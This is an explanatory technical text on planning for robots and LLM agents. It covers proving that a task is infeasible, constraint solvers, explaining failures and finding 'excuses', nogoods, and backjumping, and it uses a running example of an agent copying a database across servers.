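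A coarse grid can also suggest a path where none exists. For a robot with two joints, Thomas and colleagues found that a grid with 10° steps correctly separated the start from the goal, while 30° steps left holes in the obstacles and wrongly suggested a path. They and Rath and colleagues both treated a test scene as infeasible if a sampling planner ran for at least 30 minutes without finding a path. Such a timeout is strong evidence that no path exists, but it is not proof.

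### Running out of possibilities

Proofs can be much easier in software, where a task often has a limited number of options. Suppose the snapshot in the database example grows from 400 GB to 520 GB. The copy still needs 600 GB, server A has 500 GB free, server C has 900 GB free, and the agent may not write to server B. Five of the nine pairs of locations use B. Two more put the snapshot on A, where it no longer fits. Another puts the copy on A, where it doesn't fit either. The last puts both on C, where they need 1,120 GB and exceed the free space. All nine pairs fail, which proves that the task is impossible within the model. A check that compared only totals would have missed this, since A and C have 1,400 GB free between them.

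Trying the nine pairs is enough because the model has no actions that free space or move files. In general, a program has to search through states. It starts from the initial state, applies every possible action, and does the same for each new state until no new ones appear. In the database example, it finds only six states: no file stored, the snapshot on C, or the copy on C, each with the original database either present or deleted. None of them meets the goal, and the search ends because no states are left to explore, not because it ran out of time.

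The six states also form a certificate. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced certificates for classical planning in 2017. One kind is a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and that no action can leave. Such a set proves that no plan exists, as the wall does in motion planning. The set can have billions of members, but a certificate can describe it with a formula instead of a list. Here, the description is that at most one of the two files exists, and it is on C. A program checks the certificate by confirming that the description fits the initial state, excludes the goal and still holds after any action. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) notes that Eriksson and colleagues' certificates cover very diverse planning algorithms.

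Not every task allows such a proof. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that planning is undecidable in general when a task mixes discrete actions with continuously changing quantities, so no program can settle every such case, however long it runs. Even a finite task may have too many states to search.

*Motion Planning (In)feasibility Detection using a Prior Roadmap* (Sung and Stone, 2023) describes a program that alternates between looking for a plan and looking for a proof that none exists. The method represents the robot's possible movements as a finite network of links, each with an estimated probability of being free of collisions. The program tests the links on the path most likely to be free. If that path fails, the program looks for a *cut*, a set of blocked links that separates the start from the goal. Any cut must include at least one of the blocked links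 on the failed path, so each failure narrows the search for a proof. Because the network is finite, the program always ends with either a path or a cut. A cut proves only that this network contains no path, and the robot might still have a route that the network leaves out.

### Proofs from a constraint solver

A constraint solver returns either values that meet all the conditions or "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist. Many solvers can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the conditions that cannot all be met together. For the 520 GB snapshot, a core could consist of the two file sizes, the free space on A and C, and the ban on writing to B.

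A solver's verdict that no plan exists applies only to the problem it was given. If the solver checked only one plan skeleton, another may still work. If it checked only plans of up to ten steps, there may be a plan with eleven.

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a language model paired with a solver on travel requests that specify details such as dates, cities and a budget. The model turns each request into a list of steps and then into code, which looks up flights, hotels and other details and passes the conditions to the solver Z3. On 1,000 solvable requests from the benchmark TravelPlanner, Claude 3 Opus with the solver produced a correct plan for 93.9%. GPT-4 reached 4.4% when it wrote the plans directly from the same information. These models are old, and current ones would probably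 do much better without a solver.

If a request is unsatisfiable, the solver Z3 returns the conflicting conditions. The language model looks up alternatives and suggests a change, such as a different city or a larger budget. The user accepts or objects, and the solver tries again. Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for international trips and 12 altered TravelPlanner requests. Some of their simulated users each refused to change one thing, and others agreed to everything.

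| Version | 39 international requests | 12 TravelPlanner requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Full system, up to 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Solver gives no reasons | 63.7% | 80% |
| No solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The last row overstates the solver's contribution, because the version without it had only one round to make suggestions. The comparison with the version that gave no reasons is fairer and suggests that knowing the conflict helps. However, giving reasons did not help on either set for users who refused to change their budget.

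The experiment also shows two reasons why a solver may not settle whether a plan exists. Hao and colleagues stopped the solver after 30 minutes, and 1.3% of the 1,180 TravelPlanner requests reached this limit. The answer for those requests is "unknown", even though the solver could in principle have found a plan. The translation can also be wrong. With Mistral Large as the language model, the system delivered no plan for about 30% of the test requests, although all of them were solvable. If the model adds a condition that the user never asked for, the solver may correctly prove that the translated problem is impossible, even if the original request can be met. The agent should therefore compare each condition in the core with the original request before it reports that the task can't be done.

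### Can language models recognize unsolvable problems?

A language model can also judge directly whether a plan exists. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 100 unsolvable block-stacking tasks and 600 solvable ones. Earlier models had almost never called a task impossible, solvable or not. o1-preview sometimes did, but when the experimenters scrambled the names of the objects and actions, it also rejected more than a tenth of the solvable tasks.

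Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks in their tests of four older models without long reasoning. One task, much like the 520 GB problem, reduces a server's capacity below the demand it must absorb. The models recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. Of the 22 correct answers from models that planned in advance, 13 came from a single task, in which no gripper could pick up a ball. When the models acted step by step instead, about nine in ten of the attempts that missed the impossibility ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold.

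Newer models do much better on puzzles. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used exhaustive search and constraint solvers to establish which mazes, number puzzles and route problems had no solution, and added contradictory problems based on a mathematics competition. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested models on pictures of mazes, including 14 with an unreachable goal.

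| Test | Model | Unsolvable problems recognized | Solvable problems called unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | o1-preview | 27% | 0% |
| Block stacking, scrambled names | o1-preview | 16% | 11.5% |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini 3 | 84.1% | at most 2.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.4% | at most 11.6% |
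| Rodríguez Salgado | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 14 of 14 | at most one maze |

Peng and colleagues don't report false rejections, so their upper limits in the table come from the share of solvable problems that each model failed to solve. The averages also hide large differences between problem types. Gemini 3 recognized 91% of the unsolvable hard mazes but only 21% of the contradictory mathematics problems. A model can work through a small maze systematically but may not notice a contradiction in a problem that looks ordinary.

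The maze experiment supports this explanation. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 got only 2 of the 14 unreachable mazes right. With reasoning on, models typically converted the picture into a text grid and explored paths step by step. GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten 20-by-20 mazes and ran into its token limit. Running out of tokens during such a search doesn't show whether a path exists, just as a motion planner's timeout doesn't show whether a plan exists.

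Agent tasks are less well defined than mazes. In Sun and colleagues' tests of unsolvable planning tasks, GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of the tasks missing essential information. An agent that lacks information often has to ask for it before anyone can tell whether the task is feasible.

Even a correct verdict from a language model is not a certificate, because it gives another program nothing to check. A designer can ask the model to list the facts that make the task impossible, have code check whether they are true, and pass them to a solver. If the solver confirms that they conflict, the agent has a proof. If it doesn't, the agent should treat the model's verdict as "unknown" and continue with another method.

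### What a proof leaves open

The proof about the 520 GB snapshot assumes that each file stays in one piece. If the agent finds a tool to split the snapshot, it can put 500 GB on A and the remaining 20 GB on C, where the copy leaves 300 GB free. The task is then feasible, as it would have been with compression in the earlier log file example.

For an agent with an open tool set, a proof therefore shows only that the task is impossible with the means considered, and the agent should name those means. In this example, it could report that the job won't fit if each file must stay whole, B remains off limits and nobody frees space on A or C. The ban on B holds until the owner lifts it, but the free space may change within minutes, so the agent should record when it looked up each figure.

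A motion planner's proof has similar limits. It assumes that the obstacles stay where they are and that the robot model has the right shape. If the model surrounds the arm with spheres that are slightly too large, the planner may prove that the arm can't pass through a gap when the real arm could.

### When to ask for a proof

Proof is worth the effort when a wrong "no" would have serious consequences or be hard to correct, such as when it would lead to turning down a customer's request, buying another server, or permanently excluding part of the search. Li and Dantam illustrate the last case with a robot that must carry three cylinders past a block. The robot can't get past the block while holding a cylinder, so the motion planner proves each direct move impossible. The task planner rules those moves out and eventually proposes removing the block first. If the block is fixed, the proofs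 rule out every plan, and the robot can conclude that the task is infeasible. It couldn't conclude this if the motion planner had only timed out on those moves.

When a proof takes little computation, as with the nine pairs of locations, the agent should get one even if little depends on it. In other cases, it is enough to search within a budget and answer "unknown" if no plan is found, especially if a different plan is easy to try and the agent can return to the old one later. A timeout is stronger evidence of infeasibility when infeasible tasks are more common. Suppose a search finds a plan for 95% of feasible tasks within its budget. If half of all tasks are infeasible, a task that times out is about 95% likely to be infeasible. If only one task in a hundred is infeasible, the probability is about 17%, and giving up would usually be a mistake. A trained feasibility predictor can help decide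 where to search first, but its output is also only an estimate.

An agent can handle several uncertain plans by giving each a short search and then doubling the budget in every round. If the first budget is one second and one of $k$ candidate plans needs $T$ seconds of search, the total time is less than about $4kT$ seconds, or 200 seconds for five candidates and a ten-second search. The agent doesn't have to treat a plan as impossible just because its first search failed, and it can drop a plan permanently once it has proved the plan impossible.

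## Explaining a failure so that the next plan avoids it

When a plan fails a check, the agent will find a different one sooner if it learns why the first failed. Suppose the snapshot in the database example is 400 GB again and the agent puts both files on C. The validator stops at the copy and could report this failure in several ways.

| Report | Effect on the next plan |
|---|---|
| "The plan failed." | rules out this one plan |
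| "Copying to C failed." | suggests avoiding C for the copy |
| "Copying to C needs 600 GB, and C has 500 GB free." | shows what is missing, but not why |
| "The snapshot and the copy don't both fit on C." | rules out every plan that puts both there |
| "The plan would work if C had another 100 GB free." | gives the agent something to ask for |

The report "copying to C failed" is true but misleading, because the only plan that works also copies to C, and an agent that avoids the failed step rules that plan out. The report that the two files don't both fit is a *minimal explanation*, a set of facts and choices that together cause the failure, with none that could be left out. It includes the snapshot's location, which is the choice the agent has to change.

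### The last block and the first

*Combining task and motion planning* (Lagriffoul and Andres, 2015) shows the same problem with a robot that stacks blocks. The robot must stack blocks a, b, c and d, in that order from the bottom, at any of several locations. At location p1, a fixed obstacle leaves too little room above the pile. The robot can place the first three blocks there, but its gripper hits the obstacle when it tries to place d.

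A planner that learns only that "place d on c" failed will look for another way to reach that step. It can put two unrelated blocks, e and f, somewhere else first, move them in a different order, or add pointless moves. The number of such plans is unlimited, and they all fail at the same point because a is still on p1.

The minimal explanation leaves out e, f and the order of the moves. It says that a is on p1, b on a, c on b and d on c. If $P$ stands for the rules of the planning problem, the planner continues with

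$$P \wedge \neg\big(\text{on}(a,p_1) \wedge \text{on}(b,a) \wedge \text{on}(c,b) \wedge \text{on}(d,c)\big).$$

The goal requires the last three facts, so the planner can infer from the failure at the last step that it must not put a on p1, as it did at the first step.

### How the program finds the cause

In Lagriffoul and Andres' system, a logic solver writes the plan and a geometric program tests it. The solver searches for the shortest plan that satisfies all its rules, allowing more steps only after proving that no shorter plan does. If the geometric program finds a fault, it adds a constraint to the rules, and the solver searches again.

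The geometric program works in three stages, from rough to exact. It first computes a box containing every position that each object and gripper could have after each step. Linear inequalities connect the boxes by expressing requirements such as a gripper being just above the block it is grasping. If the inequalities have no solution, something is out of reach. If they have one, the program samples positions inside the boxes and reports a collision as unavoidable when every sample collides.

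The second stage picks out sequences of up to four actions that depend on each other physically and tests them with many grasps and positions, ignoring the rest of the plan. This test shows, for example, that a large object leaves no room in a box for another, whatever the robot does in between. The third stage looks for grasps, positions and paths for the whole plan. If it runs out of time, it produces no real explanation and only rules out plans that begin with the same actions.

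To make an explanation minimal, the program leaves out one constraint at a time and tests whether the others still conflict. If they do, it drops that constraint for good; otherwise, it puts the constraint back. A set of $n$ constraints needs $n$ tests. The procedure would go as follows for the plan with both files on C, taking the file sizes as fixed.

| Statement left out | Do the others still conflict? | Result |
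|---|---|---|
| A has 500 GB free | yes | drop it |
| The agent may not write to B | yes | drop it |
| C has 900 GB free | no | keep it |
| The snapshot goes on C | no | keep it |
| The copy goes on C | no | keep it |

The same procedure can trim an unsatisfiable core returned by a constraint solver, since a core may contain conditions that play no part in the conflict. A failure can also have more than one minimal explanation. For example, a plan that puts the snapshot on B and the copy on A fails both because the agent lacks write access to B and because the copy is too big for A. The order of the tests determines which explanation the program finds first, and the other will turn up later if it still matters.

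An explanation is more useful if it also covers similar cases. When blocks are interchangeable, Lagriffoul and Andres replace the names of particular blocks with "any block". In one of their tasks, a robot must put six blocks in a box and close the lid. Once the solver finds that the lid won't close over one stack of three, it rules out all stacks of three, and therefore all taller ones. In the database example, "the snapshot can't go on B" also applies to the copy, because the missing permission has nothing to do with the file's size. But the snapshot is smaller than the copy and fits on A, so "the copy can't go on A" doesn't apply to it.

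### What the explanations saved

Lagriffoul and Andres tested the system on four simulated tasks, then switched off the first two stages. The solver still had to produce a different plan after each failure, but no longer received information about the cause. They stopped these runs after 20 minutes.

| Task | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Stack 3 to 10 blocks near an obstacle | 91.7% of 96 runs solved | none solved |
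| Swap a cup and a tray on a crowded table | all 100 runs solved, in 12, 54 and 87 s on average for plans of 6, 8 and 10 actions | 135 and 606 s for 6 and 8 actions; 2 of 25 runs solved for 10 |
| Put six blocks in a box and close the lid | 75 of 100 runs solved within 5 minutes | none solved |
| Carry dirty objects to be cleaned and back | first plan always feasible | similar results |

Without explanations, the system couldn't handle even three blocks. A working plan takes six steps, but the solver has no information about the obstacle, so it first finds shorter plans that look valid: four with three steps, 99 with four and 1,193 with five. All 1,296 must fail before it considers a sixth step. To get through them in 20 minutes, the system would have to test more than one plan per second. With explanations, it ruled out building the pile on the table after only four or five failures on average.

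Part of this gap arises because the solver had to find the shortest plan. In the cleaning task with five objects, finding the shortest plan took two hours, while finding any plan of up to 50 steps took 28 seconds. A solver that allowed longer plans from the start might have found a working pile without explanations, but Lagriffoul and Andres didn't test this. They also play down the result for the cup and the tray, although an elevenfold slowdown is large.

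Spotting a bad pile immediately was not enough either. In another comparison, a conventional planner, FF, had a rule that discarded any state with too tall a pile under the obstacle. FF took 1.3 seconds for three blocks and 132 seconds for five, and solved no larger problems. Its estimate of the remaining work ignored the obstacle, so it kept returning to the locations that looked closest. The logic solver needed about one second of planning for five blocks and 319 seconds for ten. The comparison is only rough because the two planners had different information and aims.

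Explaining failures was not worthwhile in the cleaning task because the first plan was always physically possible, so there were no failures to explain. An LLM agent whose first plan nearly always passes its checks would also gain little from explanations.

A wrong explanation can do more damage than none, because it permanently rules out plans that would work. Lagriffoul and Andres acknowledge this risk for collisions, where their program tests a limited number of positions and may miss a free one. Its reach tests are safer, since the boxes are always larger than the space the robot can use.

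### Facts about single actions

*Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer* (Srivastava, Fang and colleagues, 2014) uses a simpler kind of report. Its task planner writes plans with placeholders such as "a grasping pose for block 1", and initially assumes that nothing is in the way. A second program tries out actual poses. If none works, it picks one, identifies what the robot would hit, and reports a fact such as "block 2 obstructs block 1" to the task planner. The task planner then replans from the failed step, moving block 2 first.

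An ordinary task planner can use such a fact without modification, whereas Lagriffoul and Andres' constraints need a planner that can reason about whole plans. The simpler reports also work well when the obstacles are movable. Srivastava and colleagues had a simulated robot retrieve an object from a cluttered table. It succeeded within ten minutes in every run with 15 objects and in 63% of runs with 40.

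In the block pile, however, the corresponding fact would be that the obstacle prevents the robot from placing d on c. The robot can't move the obstacle, and the fact doesn't mention p1. Lagriffoul and Andres object that this method assumes that a single action caused the failure and that the planner can repair the plan from the current state. If the new fact leaves the task planner without a plan, Srivastava and colleagues' program tries other poses. After a set number of attempts, it deletes everything it has learned and starts again with new random samples.

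The method provably finds a plan, if one exists with the available poses, under two main conditions. The robot must never be able to reach a dead end, and its actions may remove obstructions but not create them. The cluttered table violates the second condition, since an object may block others wherever the robot puts it down. So does the database example, where saving the snapshot uses up space that the copy may need. Facts about single actions can express that B is closed or that A is too small for the copy, but not the conflict on C, which involves two choices.

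### From nine pairs to one

Suppose the database agent knows nothing about the servers. After each failed plan, it gets a minimal explanation of the failure, extended to similar cases where it also holds.

| Failed plan | Explanation | Pairs it removes | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot on B, copy on C | nothing can go on B | 5 | 4 |
| snapshot on C, copy on A | no copy on A | 2 | 2 |
| snapshot on C, copy on C | not both on C | 1 | 1 |

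The remaining pair works. The agent can fail at most three times, whatever order it tries the pairs in. If it were told only "failed", it could fail eight times, or more if it forgot which pairs it had tried.

Explaining a failure helps more as the task gets larger. If an agent must assign each of twenty files to one of ten servers and learns that one server accepts no files, it can rule out $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of the possible assignments. A plain "failed" would let it rule out only the assignment it tried.

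Software should store each explanation together with the facts behind it. For example, the rule "Not both on C" is true only while C has less than 1,000 GB free. If someone deletes old files from C, the agent must be able to drop this rule without losing the one about B.

### Excuses: what would make the task possible

When the snapshot grows to 520 GB, all nine pairs fail, and the agent needs to know what would have to change. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) defines an *excuse* as a change to the initial state that would make an unsolvable task solvable. The change cannot alter facts that contribute directly to the goal, so "the copy already exists" doesn't count.

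An excuse is *acceptable* if no part of the change would be enough by itself. For the 520 GB snapshot, and considering only permissions and disk space, there are three:

- write access to B, which has 800 GB free and could hold either file
- another 20 GB on A, which would make room for the snapshot
- another 220 GB on C, which would make room for both files

An agent that asks for both write access to B and more space on A is asking for too much.

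Göbelbecker and colleagues also prefer causes further back. In their example, a robot wants to enter room 1, but the door is locked and the key is in room 2, behind another locked door. An unlocked door to room 1 would solve the problem, but the robot could unlock that door itself if it could reach the key, so they consider the key's location a better excuse. Among the *good* excuses that remain after such comparisons, a *perfect* one has the lowest cost, based on the costs the designer assigns to each kind of change.

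An ordinary planner can find excuses if the designer adds imaginary actions such as "grant write access to B". The planner may use them only before the first real action, and each costs more than any plan made only of real actions, so a planner that minimizes cost will change as little as possible. The imaginary actions at the start of its plan are the excuse, and the remaining actions then complete the task.

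Göbelbecker and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems after removing necessary facts or objects. A fast search that doesn't guarantee the lowest cost found most excuses for delivery and planetary rover problems within seconds. It often took minutes on storage problems and failed on the largest ones. A search that guarantees the lowest cost often reached its 30-minute limit. For three servers, trying out changes in ordinary code would be enough.

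The database agent can now report that the files don't fit and name the three changes, any of which would help. The weight given to each change should reflect what it means to the people who would have to approve it. Freeing 20 GB on A is probably a smaller request than opening a server that its owner has closed to the agent.

Preferring deeper causes is risky when the agent lacks a permission. Suppose the planner's model includes an action that lets administrators grant write access. The preferred excuse would then be that the agent isn't an administrator, because an administrator could grant itself write access to B. The agent would end up asking for far more power than the task needs. A designer can prevent this by leaving actions that grant permissions out of the model, so that the agent asks only for write access to B.

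### Do language models use the details?

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM³*, tested the effect of giving GPT-4 Turbo feedback on failed movements. The model had to pack boxes into a basket, choosing both the actions and the coordinates. A motion planner tested each action and reported whether the chosen position was free, out of reach, or in collision with a named object. In the comparison runs, the model could try again but did not get these reports.

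The experiment covered five levels of difficulty and two prompting methods, with ten attempts at each combination. The model succeeded in 79 of 100 attempts with feedback and 57 of 100 without. In a separate test, the actions were fixed and the model chose only the coordinates. It needed an average of 7.9 tries with feedback and 10.8 without, compared with 109.6 for random choice. Feedback therefore reduced the number of tries much less than the model's existing ability to estimate where a box might fit.

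Wang and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes kept adjusting the failed action without changing earlier ones. The feedback identified the box in the way, but did not indicate that the model should have put that box somewhere else. A message such as "place d on c failed" can lead to the same mistake.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argue that detailed criticism matters much less than people assume. They gave GPT-4 up to 15 attempts at each of 100 problems per puzzle type, and a sound program checked every answer. The table shows how many problems GPT-4 solved with different kinds of feedback. The last column gives the results when the model received only the original question each time, with no feedback or record of earlier attempts.

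| Puzzle | One attempt | Only "wrong" | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Block stacking, disguised names | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

For three of the four puzzles, the details in the feedback made almost no difference, and fresh attempts did about as well as feedback or somewhat worse. Fresh attempts also use far fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. But in ordinary block stacking, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, which is far too much to be chance with 100 problems, so Stechly and colleagues go too far when they describe the differences as very small overall. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*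 (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports a smaller rise, from 74% to 86%, in an earlier test on 50 problems.

The two kinds of block stacking differ only in the names they use, so the feedback contained the same information in both. GPT-4 could use that information when the names were familiar but not when they were disguised. How useful detailed feedback is therefore depends partly on the model, and results for GPT-4 may not hold for newer models.

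A recent experiment nevertheless points the same way. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) tested models that accept images and repair their plans for spatial puzzles. The models succeeded 36.1% of the time when they were told only that a plan was wrong, 35.4% when they were told the type of error and the cells where it occurred, and 39.6% when they saw three images. Five fresh attempts gave 36.5%. With equal numbers of tokens, fresh attempts and images did about equally well.

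The same experiment shows why repairs failed. After seeing images, the models fixed the fault in 175 of 417 first revisions, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. Of those 175 revised plans, 132 failed somewhere else and the other 43 solved the puzzle. The models used the feedback, but mostly to make local repairs that caused or left another fault.

None of these experiments tested minimal explanations. The failure reports showed where a plan failed, which may be far from the choice that caused the failure. The closest test is Hao and colleagues' travel planner, which made more impossible requests feasible when the solver identified the conflicting conditions. This result is encouraging, but the model was suggesting changes to the request, which is closer to finding an excuse than to repairing a plan.

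Other researchers try to make models better at using feedback. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trains models to correct their plans using a validator's reports. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) trains a separate model to turn an explanation of the failure into a few edits instead of rewriting the whole plan. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* finds the first wrong step and supplies the correct output for it. This method needs a program that already has the right answer, and an agent working on a new task usually lacks one.

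A designer's first priority is a sound yes-or-no verdict on the plan, since that accounts for most of the improvement in these tests. Adding the failed precondition to the feedback is easy when the checker already produces it, but it is worth testing whether this helps a particular model more than using the same number of tokens for fresh attempts.

### Making an explanation binding

A logic solver can't return a plan that violates one of its constraints. Adding "not both on C" removes every plan that puts both the snapshot and the copy on C, and it lets the solver infer that if the snapshot is on C, the copy must go elsewhere. Adding the same sentence to a language model's prompt makes some plans less likely without ruling any out.

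A model that satisfies each of ten constraints 95% of the time, independently, satisfies all ten in only about 60% of its plans. Errors compound in the same way for a judge of long plans. A long prompt full of past failures may make the model violate constraints more often.

The remedy is to keep the explanations in code as well as in the prompt. Programmers who write constraint solvers use the word *nogood* for a combination of choices that can't be part of any solution. The three explanations in the database example become four nogoods, because "nothing on B" covers two files:

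```
nogoods = [
    {"snapshot": "B"},
    {"copy": "B"},
    {"copy": "A"},
    {"snapshot": "C", "copy": "C"},
]

def violated(plan):
    return [n for n in nogoods
            if all(plan.get(k) == v for k, v in n.items())]
```

The function compares a plan with the list and returns every nogood the plan contains. It also works on unfinished plans that leave some locations open. If it finds any nogoods, the software rejects the plan before any slow test or real action and sends those nogoods to the model. The model can still propose a bad plan, but the check will catch any mistake already on the list.

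Some constraints can be built into the tool. If nothing can go on B, the software can remove B from the destinations that the copying tool accepts. If a constraint rules out a combination of choices, the software can update the list after each choice, or it can let the model write only "save, copy, delete" and have a solver fill in locations that satisfy the constraints, so the model doesn't have to handle them.

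The quality of explanations matters more when code enforces them, because a model may ignore a wrong explanation, but code will apply it every time. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4's criticisms of graph colorings often cited connections that didn't exist. A nogood should therefore come from a sound check or from a model's suggestion that code has confirmed. Unconfirmed suggestions can stay in the prompt as hints. A timeout shouldn't produce a nogood.

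## Choosing which earlier decision to revise

When none of a step's options work, the agent has to change an earlier decision. An explanation of the failure can show which one, but many agents have no such explanation and revise whatever they decided last. This wastes work if their latest decisions have nothing to do with the failure.

### Backtracking and backjumping

Suppose the database agent makes four planning decisions in order. It assigns the 400 GB snapshot to server C, picks one of four time slots for the move, picks one of five texts for a notice to users, and then looks for a server for the 600 GB copy. None of the three servers will work, because A is too small, the agent may not write to B, and the snapshot leaves too little space on C.

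*Chronological backtracking* returns to the most recent decision that still has an untried option, which here is the notice text. The agent picks the second text, checks the three servers again and gets the same results. After all five texts have failed, it tries the second time slot with each text. It makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 checks before it reconsiders the snapshot, and the last 57 could not have succeeded. *Backjumping* returns directly to a decision that contributed to the failure. After the first three checks, the agent changes the snapshot's location to A and soon finds that the copy fits on C.

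The waste grows exponentially with the number of unrelated decisions. With ten such decisions and four options for each, backtracking would make about three million checks. Code can make 60 checks almost instantly, but if a language model has to write out each new plan, the 20 combinations of slot and text require 20 model calls.

### What makes a jump safe

A jump is *safe* if it skips no solution. *Learning to Correct Mistakes* (Sung, Wang and Stone, 2022) defines this for a search that makes decisions in a fixed order. A jump back to decision $k$ is safe if, with $k$ and everything before it unchanged, the dead end would remain whatever the agent chose for the later decisions. The culprit is the earliest decision to which the search can safely jump. In the database example, the agent could safely jump to the text, the slot or the snapshot, so the snapshot's location is the culprit.

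The situation changes if a fourth server, D, has 700 GB free but accepts large files only at night. If the agent has chosen a daytime slot, all four servers fail. Jumping straight back to the snapshot decision would now be unsafe, because it would skip a plan that works: snapshot on C, night slot, copy on D.

Ginsberg, in *Dynamic Backtracking*, describes a rule that avoids this mistake. For each failed option, the program records the earlier decisions that rule it out. A and B would fail whatever the agent had decided, so they add nothing to the record. C fails because of the snapshot, and D because of the time slot. The program returns to the most recent decision on record, the time slot, and keeps the snapshot as part of the reason that slot failed. If every slot fails, it goes back to the snapshot.

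Ginsberg proves that this method always finds a solution if one exists and visits fewer combinations than chronological backtracking. If the record is empty when a decision runs out of options, no earlier decision caused the failure, so the task is impossible within the model. The proof assumes that the recorded reasons are correct. For example, if the program had recorded only the snapshot, it would have missed the night slot.

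### Keeping unrelated decisions

Jumping to the snapshot normally erases the time slot and the notice text, even though nothing is wrong with them. Ginsberg gives the example of a program that colors a map of the United States so that neighboring states have different colors. It colors the states along the Mississippi, part of the West and then the whole East before getting stuck at Nevada. Jumping back to Arizona discards the East's colors, and the program may have to work them out again many times.

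*Dynamic backtracking* changes only the decision blamed for the failure. It keeps the later decisions and deletes only the recorded reasons that depended on the old choice. Ginsberg compared it with ordinary backjumping on 19 crossword grids, with 100 attempts at each and a limit of 1,000 backtracks. Both methods always succeeded on 13 grids. On the five hardest, dynamic backtracking succeeded in 10 to 100 of the 100 attempts per grid, and backjumping in 0 to 30. Keeping the later decisions can also slow the search, because they restrict the new choice. On some map-coloring problems, dynamic backtracking did up to about four times worse.

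An LLM agent can use the same idea by changing the snapshot's location and leaving the notice alone, unless the notice mentions that location. Most language models write from left to right, so they tend to regenerate everything that follows a change. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) describes a planner built for local edits. After a failure, a separate model marks the steps to revise, or marks none. The planner then rewrites only the marked steps, using the text before and after them as context.

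A program can often avoid jumping by *forward checking*, which tests after each decision whether later steps still have a workable option. Choosing the copy's location immediately after the snapshot's would also help, because backtracking would then return to the right decision without a jump. *Conflict-Directed Backjumping Revisited* (2011) proves that there is always an order of decisions that makes backjumping unnecessary, and that backjumping helps less the more a search checks ahead. A designer should therefore put related decisions next to each other before building anything more elaborate.

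### Learning to guess the culprit

Working out which earlier decision caused a failure is harder for a robot, because it has infinitely many positions to try and one badly placed object can affect many later movements. Sung and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to predict which one it was. In their packing task, a simulated robot puts ten objects into a cabinet that is open on one side, so an object near the entrance can block the rest. In their obstacle task, it moves ten boxes out of its way and then carries a target box to a goal. The plan skeleton is fixed, and the search chooses only the details, such as where to put each object.

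The training labels came from problems that ordinary backtracking had solved. At each dead end, the program recorded the positions chosen so far. When the search first got past the blocked step, the program labeled the earliest position that had changed as the culprit. This is a reasonable estimate, because backtracking changes an early decision only after trying the sampled alternatives for later ones.

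Some of the networks learned to predict the culprit directly. Others estimated, after each decision, whether the blocked step was still possible, and identified the culprit as the first decision after which the estimate was too low. The table shows the best result for each task. Visited nodes are the points in the search tree that the planner examined. The last row is an estimate that assumes the training problems took as long as the test problems.

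| | Packing | Movable obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes visited, backtracking | 4,414 | about 210,000 |
| Nodes visited, learned jumps | 2,062 | 425 |
| Time per problem, backtracking | 202 s | 17 hours |
| Time per problem, learned jumps | 122 s | 68 s |
| Training problems | 500 | 250 |
| Computing time for the training data | 28 hours | 179 days |

The gain was much larger with obstacles. Sung and colleagues suggest that the decision that caused a dead end is easier to predict there because moving one box doesn't affect whether the robot can move another. Most of the boxes, like the time slot and the notice text, were probably also irrelevant to any given dead end.

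Generating the training data took a lot of computation, although many processors could share the work. At these rates, the robot would have to solve about 250 more obstacle problems, or about 1,260 more packing problems, before the time saved equaled the time spent on data. The networks worked on problems with 11 and 12 objects after training on ten, but Sung and colleagues tested them only with the same cabinet and the same fixed obstacles. Each plan skeleton also needs its own network. Few software agents repeat one kind of task often enough to justify this much training.

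### Why rough guesses still help

In the packing task, the networks identified the exact decision that caused the failure only 39% to 44% of the time. They jumped back too far in about 30% of cases and not far enough in slightly fewer. Wrong guesses were less than two decisions off on average.

A jump that stops short of the faulty decision can still skip a lot of useless work. If the database agent always jumps from the copy to the time slot, it makes 4 × 3 = 12 checks instead of 60 before it reconsiders the snapshot. If a jump goes too far, the search has to redo some good decisions, but it reaches the faulty one again on its way forward. This is harmless in Sung and colleagues' best algorithm because it draws new positions each time it returns to a decision and never rules one out permanently. A program that permanently rules out options could lose a solution by jumping too far.

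Even jumping back a fixed number of decisions helped when the jump was short. Always going back two, three or four decisions took about 2,900 to 3,300 nodes, compared with 4,414 for backtracking. Going back six took 8,360, and always starting again took 11,212. The decision that caused the failure was 2.4 decisions back on average, which explains why short jumps did well.

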